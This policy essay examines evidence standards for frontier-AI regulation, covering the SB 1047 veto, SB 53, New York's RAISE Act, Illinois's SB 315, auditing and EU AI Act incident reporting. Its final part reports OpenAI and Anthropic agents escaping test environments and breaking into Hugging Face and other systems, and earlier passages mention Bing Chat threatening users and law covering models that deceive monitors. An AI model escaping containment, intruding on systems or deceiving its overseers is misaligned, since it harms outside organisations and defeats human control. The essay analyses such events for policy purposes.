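Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers still lacked standardised evaluations that could confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also expected that developers would stop publishing models for others to download and adapt, because the bill could make them liable for what other people did with them.

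A week later Lofgren and seven other Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They said it would bring "very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from an industry coalition, calls the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" on the grounds that there were no real-world examples of such misuse.

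Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the risks were well documented. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with weapons as a possible danger of their own models, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Wiener argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never passing a law. Four senior academics, three of them AI researchers, also supported the bill and, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

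Lofgren demanded stronger evidence for the bill's benefits than for its harms. She warned that companies might leave California or withhold their models, but this was also a forecast, and her main example was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. Wiener replied that similar predictions about earlier Californian laws, including the one on data privacy, had been wrong. Lofgren's point about missing evaluations was stronger, and two years later developers still could not test conclusively whether a model would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon.

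Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that the bill was not informed by an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, yet covered only the most expensive models. Smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

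These objections support different conclusions. Concern about small models is a reason to extend a law, and Newsom offered no more evidence for the danger from those models than Wiener had for the dangers his bill addressed. In a statement on the California State Senate's website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The bill would also have required developers to test their models, record the results and report incidents, so the veto prevented the state from collecting some of the evidence that Newsom wanted.

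### Three answers to missing evidence

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and that major legislation may do more harm than good without a clear understanding of the risks. They do not specify how high the standard should be or whether SB 1047 counted as highly committal.

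Bommasani and colleagues proposed more research on marginal risk, more transparency, and early warning through tests and incident reports. They also wanted a kind of if-then commitment for governments, a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. However, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, interpreted many calls for evidence-based policy at the time to mean that governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until more was known.

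Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, goes further in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), written with Sayash Kapoor. They reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. In a July 2024 essay they also argue that there is no established theory from which to derive the probability, which leaves only personal judgement. They think the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

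Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. For uncertain risks of catastrophe, Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He regarded SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

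In the first section's example, the worst outcome with the rule is its cost of 200 million euros, while the worst outcome without it is an accident costing 100 billion. Maximin therefore favours the rule. It would still favour the rule if the probability of an accident were one in a billion, or if the rule cost 50 billion a year. Tokson avoids this by limiting the strategy to "nontrivial" risks, so someone still has to judge whether the probability is large enough to matter.

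A milder version of maximin compares expected losses under the most pessimistic probability that experts consider credible. If that probability is 0.3% a year, the expected loss without the rule is 300 million euros, which is more than the rule's cost, so the legislature should adopt it. If the legislature minimises regret instead, it should reject the rule, as the first section's calculation for the same range showed. Two reasonable methods for deciding without reliable probabilities can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

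*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that precaution can distort priorities and stifle innovation. It recommends regulating language models case by case in specific applications. This approach would suit a medical chatbot but seems less useful against someone who misuses a general-purpose model to make a pathogen, because no company offers that as an application.

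In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree with Bommasani and colleagues that evidence is indispensable, but differ on how to legislate when it is lacking. They consider limited science a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because laws that require tests, documentation and incident reports produce the missing knowledge. They propose 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They think even a crude compute threshold does little harm when the duties it triggers are as light as registration.

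One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. SB 1047 included this idea, but in February 2025 Casper and colleagues found it in none of the seven jurisdictions they examined. By their reasoning, weak evidence was a reason to oppose the bill's ban on risky releases but to support most of its other duties.

### What expert estimates are worth

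Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts put the probability of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. The largest survey of this kind, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, only partly supports this. Of the 2,778 AI researchers it covered, between 38% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave a median of about 0.4%.

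Tokson argues that such estimates can still rest on evidence. An analyst can break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each from past cases, and multiply the probabilities. AI systems already outperform people in some narrow fields. Some have behaved in ways their designers did not intend. One that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted the data instead. Past extinctions show what can happen to species when a more capable one spreads.

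Dividing the problem into steps makes the assumptions visible, but it also compounds the uncertainty. If an analyst can narrow the probability of each of three steps only to between 10% and 50%, a fivefold range, the probability of all three lies between 0.1% and 12.5%, a 125-fold range.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right that estimates of extinction are too unreliable for an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But their argument does not apply to most of what SB 1047 covered. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill was about severe but more tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid. Large cyberattacks have happened before, including NotPetya in 2017, which did about $10 billion of damage, 20 times the bill's threshold. Analysts can use records of such attacks to estimate how often they happen without AI, and then argue about how much a model would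 add. They have less evidence for biological weapons, but uplift trials and tests of the models at least limit the guesswork.

### Who holds the evidence, and whether a law can be undone

A legislature that bases its decisions on existing evidence depends on what people have chosen to study and publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, an AI assistant released by Microsoft in February 2023 that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A liability law on its own could give companies more reason to avoid written records, so Casper and colleagues want to make documentation compulsory.

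Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had company ties that the statement did not disclose. In October 2024 the signatories added a notice that some had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. This is a good reason to read the statement carefully, but it does not refute the argument. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison shows how companies can misuse such calls, but doctors in 1965 already had data on large numbers of deaths from smoking, and no comparable data existed for AI catastrophes in 2024.

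The demand for strong evidence before "committal" policy makes most sense if laws are hard to reverse. Temporary AI rules could become permanent, as the EU's ban on virginiamycin did. Critics of process regulation also fear it will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information it produced persuaded policymakers to go further, which they see as the purpose of evidence-based policy. That is a little optimistic, since an agency with staff and a budget may favour more regulation regardless of the information.

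Some decisions by developers are even harder to reverse. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, neither the company nor a government can retrieve every copy. A legislature that waits can still pass a law next year, but it will come too late for models people have already downloaded.

### The cost of waiting

The value of waiting for evidence can be calculated in the 100-billion-euro example. Suppose the yearly probability of an accident is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The rule costs 200 million euros a year and removes the risk. Without it, the expected loss is the average of 10 million and 1 billion euros, or 505 million a year.

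If the legislature knew the true probability, it would adopt the rule only in the dangerous case. It would pay 200 million a year in that case and accept an expected loss of 10 million a year in the other, an average of 105 million. Keeping the rule in both cases would cost 200 million a year, so full knowledge is worth 95 million a year.

Suppose research would reveal the true probability after one year. If the legislature has no rule during that year, the year costs 505 million instead of 200 million. The extra 305 million takes about three years to recover at 95 million a year. If the legislature adopts the rule immediately and does the research while the rule is in force, it gets the same knowledge without the extra cost.

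| Policy | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | €2,525 million |
| Adopt it now and never reconsider | €1,000 million |
| Do the research for a year, then decide | €925 million |
| Adopt it now, do the research, then keep or repeal it | €620 million |

The last policy assumes that the legislature will repeal a rule once it proves unnecessary. If the chance of repeal is only 50%, the expected cost rises to 810 million, still less than the cost of waiting. Over five years, waiting is cheaper if the chance of repeal is below about 20%. Opponents who think that laws almost never disappear therefore have a coherent argument, though an expiry date in the law would address much of it.

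The result also depends on the even odds. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism might give the higher probability a weight of only 10%. The expected loss without the rule would then be 109 million a year, and it would be cheaper to do the research first. Adopting the rule immediately pays for itself in the first year only if the weight on the higher probability is above about 19%. The calculation cannot settle whether the pessimistic expert estimates deserve that much weight.

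Waiting helps only if somebody does the research. If there is a 50% chance that the probability of an accident is 1%, a year without one would lower that chance only to 49.8%. If a process law costing 20 million euros produced the knowledge in a year, the five-year cost would be 945 million euros. That is much better than never acting, but the public would still face the full risk during the first year. Casper and colleagues' proposal therefore works best if the danger is not imminent, or if the law also requires some inexpensive safeguards.

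A year is also an optimistic estimate for frontier AI. The trial with 153 novices took about that long from its first sessions to its published results, and it did not settle whether models help novices make a virus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about one of the main AI research conferences, recommends pursuing rigorous evidence and scientific consensus aggressively, but acknowledges that both often emerge slowly. Even then, a legislature may have to decide again for newer models before it has finished learning from its last decision.

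### After the veto

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and other experts would help the state analyse frontier models and their risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had signed the statement by Bommasani and colleagues a few days earlier. She led the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and they published the final version in June 2025.

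The report took no position on any particular bill, but it partly agreed with SB 1047's supporters. It accepted modelling, simulations and comparisons with other technologies as evidence, as well as harms that had already happened. It argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. A press release by Wiener quotes the report's finding on the evidence that AI models contribute to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. The report recommended disclosure by developers, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, all similar to measures on Casper and colleagues' list.

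In July 2025, 20 scholars published an article in *Science* with similar recommendations. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents it in an interview with Bommasani, the lead author. The scholars call on governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to encourage testing before release, and to protect independent researchers from legal action. They warn that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and cite tobacco and fossil fuels, as Casper and colleagues had done. They do not repeat the 2024 statement's demand that highly committal policy meet a high standard of evidence.

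The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because many of the same people wrote them. All 17 signatories of the 2024 statement are among the article's 20 authors, and the other three had worked on the California report. Stronger evidence is that this group now supported mandatory disclosure as a way to produce evidence, as Casper and colleagues had urged in February. Wiener used the report's recommendations in his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

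Neither document endorsed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. That ban was the part of SB 1047 that depended most on unsettled science. Tokson's argument would support such a ban even without reliable estimates of how likely harm is. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but neither they nor Bommasani and colleagues say how much evidence would be enough to end the delay.

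## State laws that require disclosure, incident reports and audits

Wiener left the ban on risky releases out of his next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires all frontier developers to publish basic information about each new model and to report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish their rules for managing catastrophic risk and follow them. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. None of the three laws requires a developer to prove that its model is safe enough to release.

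### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. A small company with a dangerous model therefore has few duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that further legislation might be needed for such companies.

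A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
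- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Legislators needed a precise cutoff, and their choice of 50 people isn't a scientific finding. In July 2025 the bill still set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. With the cutoff at more than 50, an incident that seriously injures 51 people passes the threshold, but one that kills 50 does not.

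The definition sets no threshold for probability. In the first section's example, experts put the yearly chance of a 100-billion-euro accident between 0.01% and 1%. That loss is far above SB 53's damage threshold, but the law does not settle whether a chance of 1 in 10,000 is "material". A court might borrow from securities law, where the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size. Judge Wright reasoned similarly about leaded petrol. On that reading, even a small chance of an enormous catastrophe could be material. The vagueness matters less than it would have in SB 1047, because SB 53 uses the definition mainly to determine what a developer has to assess and report.

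SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The comparison is therefore with what people could find without foundation models, so a developer cannot argue that its model adds no marginal risk because competitors' models give the same dangerous information.

### Three invented cases

The definition clearly covers the following hypothetical case. A frontier model guides a small group through making a nerve agent and corrects mistakes that no published source would have helped them find. The group kills 80 people at a railway station. The developer's own tests had shown that the model could give this kind of help, so the risk was foreseeable.

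Now suppose that a popular chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about medicines, and 400 people die in separate households over two years, five times as many as in the previous example. This case is clearly outside the definition because the deaths do not come from a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the list. The definition leaves out discrimination and gradual damage to elections for similar reasons. Families could still sue the developer under ordinary liability law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

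The third case is borderline. A company lets a model manage its computers overnight, unsupervised. The model finds a flaw in widely used software, breaks into 3,000 other companies and deletes their data. The losses average $400,000 per company and total $1.2 billion. If each break-in is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. A court would probably treat one night's attacks by one model as a single incident, but it would then have to decide which losses count. SB 53 counts only damage to property or loss of property. If a quarter of the total is sales lost while systems were down, a court might exclude that part, and the remaining $900 million would be below the threshold.

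SB 53 covers a model's help with weapons, but it appears to cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight or evades control. If a criminal directed a model throughout an attack that shut down a power grid, the attack could do billions of dollars of damage without meeting California's definition. SB 1047 did cover precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure, and the EU's Code of Practice covers models that make attacks easier for people.

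### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from models it uses internally. It must comply with this framework and review it every year. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

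Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. In it, large developers must summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report, so a company that already publishes detailed system cards may have little to add.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This may be the most useful disclosure in the law, because it can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen.

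Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
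- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it

Only the last kind covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If spies stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until somebody was hurt. This is a serious gap in a law meant to give early warning, and it matters for the intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

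SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. SB 53 does not place this heavy burden of proof on developers when the question is whether their models are dangerous.

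From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers. The review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so regulators cannot expect regular advice on whether the law's list of catastrophes is still right.

### New York and Illinois

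New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the state scaled it back after pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

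New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) now repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
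|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

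In Illinois the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and New York's rule is similar. A developer therefore can't wait to report until an internal investigation has removed every doubt. The first report may contain mistakes, but all three states let developers amend it.

New York's law requires a developer's framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write regulations, including ones that add reporting duties, so New York could respond to new evidence without passing another statute. This flexibility could matter more than the difference in deadlines.

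Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair because the laws share definitions but differ in their deadlines and audit requirements. A developer that sells the same model nationwide will probably find it easiest to follow the strictest version of each rule.

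### What an auditor can check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as part of a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks, disclosures and audits, but does not certify that a model is safe.

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how an auditor gathers and weighs evidence. Financial auditors also compare a company's accounts with accounting standards, which define terms such as revenue and debt. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53, like the EU's AI Act, leaves the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. Auditors under the Illinois law therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's own framework.

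This can produce perverse results. Suppose two companies test whether their models can take over a simulated computer network, and both promise extra safeguards if the true success rate could be above 20%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts promised in the framework | 100 | 10 |
| Attempts made, all of them failures | 60 | 10 |
| Highest success rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) | 4.9% | 25.9% |
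| Kept its promise on the number of attempts | No | Yes |

Company A has much stronger evidence that its model is below the limit, but the auditor may have to report a deviation. Company B ran every test it promised, but because it stated its limit clearly, an alert auditor could still object that ten failures do not rule out a rate above 20%. If its framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor would have little to object to. Audits of this kind give companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

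The auditor can still compare published summaries with the full test results, check whether the promised tests took place before release, and find out whether the managers responsible for safety had any real authority. SB 315 gives it access to unredacted versions of published documents and all other materials it reasonably needs. Outsiders have had to trust developers on most of these points, and an audit would make it riskier for a company to publish a misleading summary.

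The developer may ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but they make a complicated set of tests harder to check. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Auditors may also lack independence, because the developer chooses and pays them. SB 315 forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the findings. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Even an investigator that receives no fee can depend on the company it examines. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of State Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the research organisation METR used about 400,000 dollars' worth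 of free computing credits from OpenAI in its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR's investigation was not an audit under state law, but auditors of other frontier models may also need expensive access that only the developer can provide.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on the supply and quality of AI auditors. McNerney's SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. These organisations would assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises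 a version of the bill from before its enactment, which barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

California's SB 53 requires no audits. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required them from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature dropped the requirement. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Certification can keep out unqualified or compromised auditors, but auditors would still lack a way to measure safety. If certified auditors published their methods, they might gradually develop one, much as accountants developed their standards through practice.

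### Federal pre-emption

Under the U.S. Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to take control of AI regulation away from the states. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

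States kept passing AI laws after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, and Illinois and California passed their auditing laws in 2026. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). McNerney said the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess the safety risks of AI when SB 813 became law (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

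The state laws also allow for future federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois allows a similar substitution, but only if the federal regime also requires independent audits. Congress is not bound by that condition, and if it adopted SB 53 as a national standard and barred states from going further, the Illinois audits would end before anyone had learned whether they worked.

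### Documents, safety and evidence

Critics most often say that these laws produce documents rather than safety. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce compliance. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The state can share the reports with legislators and the governor, but these copies may be redacted.

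The penalties are also small for these companies. If a developer expects a new product to bring in a billion dollars a year, delaying its release by a week to follow the developer's own framework would cost about 19 million dollars in revenue. The penalty for a first violation is at most one million. A company that cared only about money would violate the framework even if certain to be caught. Damage to its reputation, or the risk of a later negligence suit, may deter it more than the fine.

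A developer can also avoid a violation by amending its framework. All three laws allow this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could apparently relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories only five business days to send a revised framework to the AI Office. A better rule would require publication before a developer could rely on the change. The existing rule still creates a record that legislators can use to see whether companies tend to relax their limits shortly before a release.

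Supporters reply that governments cannot regulate risks they know nothing about. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047, but argues that governments need developers to disclose their models' capabilities and their risk assessments to track and respond to the dangers. Casper and colleagues made the same case for evidence-seeking laws.

How much the laws teach legislators will depend on which events developers must report. Suppose again that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1%. If developers report only catastrophes, about 300 years without a report would have to pass before officials could reject the higher figure at the usual 95% level of confidence. Now suppose that there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and that developers must report those too. At the higher probability, officials should then expect

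100 × 0.01 = 1 report a year,

and the chance of three years without one is about 5%. At the lower probability, they should expect one report a century. Three years of silence would be enough to reject the higher figure.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is invented, and nobody knows the real ratio for frontier AI. The calculation also assumes that developers notice near misses and report them honestly. But it suggests that lowering the threshold for incident reports would improve the evidence more than shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. New York's office may be able to lower the threshold by regulation, while California would probably have to amend its statute.

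From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Several generations of models will probably appear before legislators can compare reports from all three states.

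## The 2026 agent intrusions and the first use of the AI Act's powers

In the first half of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had compromised some of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). More than 700 agents took part. Other models and datasets on the platform were unaffected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three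 organisations during tests. It later became public that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and that others had used a German-language website as a makeshift forum.

AI agents have now broken into other companies' computers, so this harm is no longer theoretical. Two years earlier, the industry coalition NetChoice had called the harms that SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical". But the laws on frontier models do not mention agents breaking out of tests. Each law has its own categories, and the attacks fit most of these categories poorly.

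### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
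- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and the company contained it, so any disruption was reversible. The third outcome would apply if the agents had obtained personal data in breach of data protection law. The fourth depends on whether a compromised computer system counts as seriously harmed property, which the Act does not settle. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

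The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer. It sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks in the cybersecurity category, so a signatory would have difficulty arguing that an attack by hundreds of its own agents fell outside it. The signatory could still argue that the Code cannot widen the Act, so a breach has to meet the definition in Article 3(49) before any deadline applies.

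OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers made that incident public in September, about four months after it happened. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI answered that it could not confirm this and that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks.

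Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Euractiv writes that it did not, while *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Commission had confirmed receiving a report. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because Hennis's article appeared ten days earlier, on a training company's blog. But Hennis is probably right that agents filling a dormant website with messages does not meet the statutory definition of a serious incident.

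The definition leaves developers to decide whether borderline events are serious, and they have a commercial reason to decide that they are not. To weaken this incentive, a recital in the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Code also refers to near misses, a term the Act does not use. Hennis points out that a near miss can oblige signatories to reassess their safety framework or update a model's report. But the Code doesn't require them to report each near miss separately to the AI Office, which therefore misses much of the most informative data.

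### Tests before release

Article 2(8) may exclude most of these events from the AI Act. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules because it involved an unreleased model in an internal evaluation. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He argues that aviation handles this better because independent accident investigators also cover test flights.

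One argument on the other side comes from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies. It points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it should not protect tests of that model. This argument would not apply to an attack by unreleased models alone.

A Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits an accidental escape badly, because a developer chooses to run such a trial.

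The incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also support it, because they treat everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, before and after release. An unreleased version of a model already on sale could therefore come under the duties that apply to the released one.

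After *Fidenato*, the Commission probably could not use the precautionary principle to override a specific exclusion in the statute. It would do better to argue that an attack on another company's servers isn't testing in any ordinary sense, even if it began as a test. The legislature exempted testing so that researchers could work freely on products that could not yet affect anyone. This seems the best reading of Article 2(8), but it would still exempt an escape that the developer stopped before it reached an outside system.

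Timing is another obstacle. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only fine developers from 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer would surely object to a fine for what it did in July. The Commission could more safely rely on failures that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that the developer had not corrected.

### The same events under SB 53

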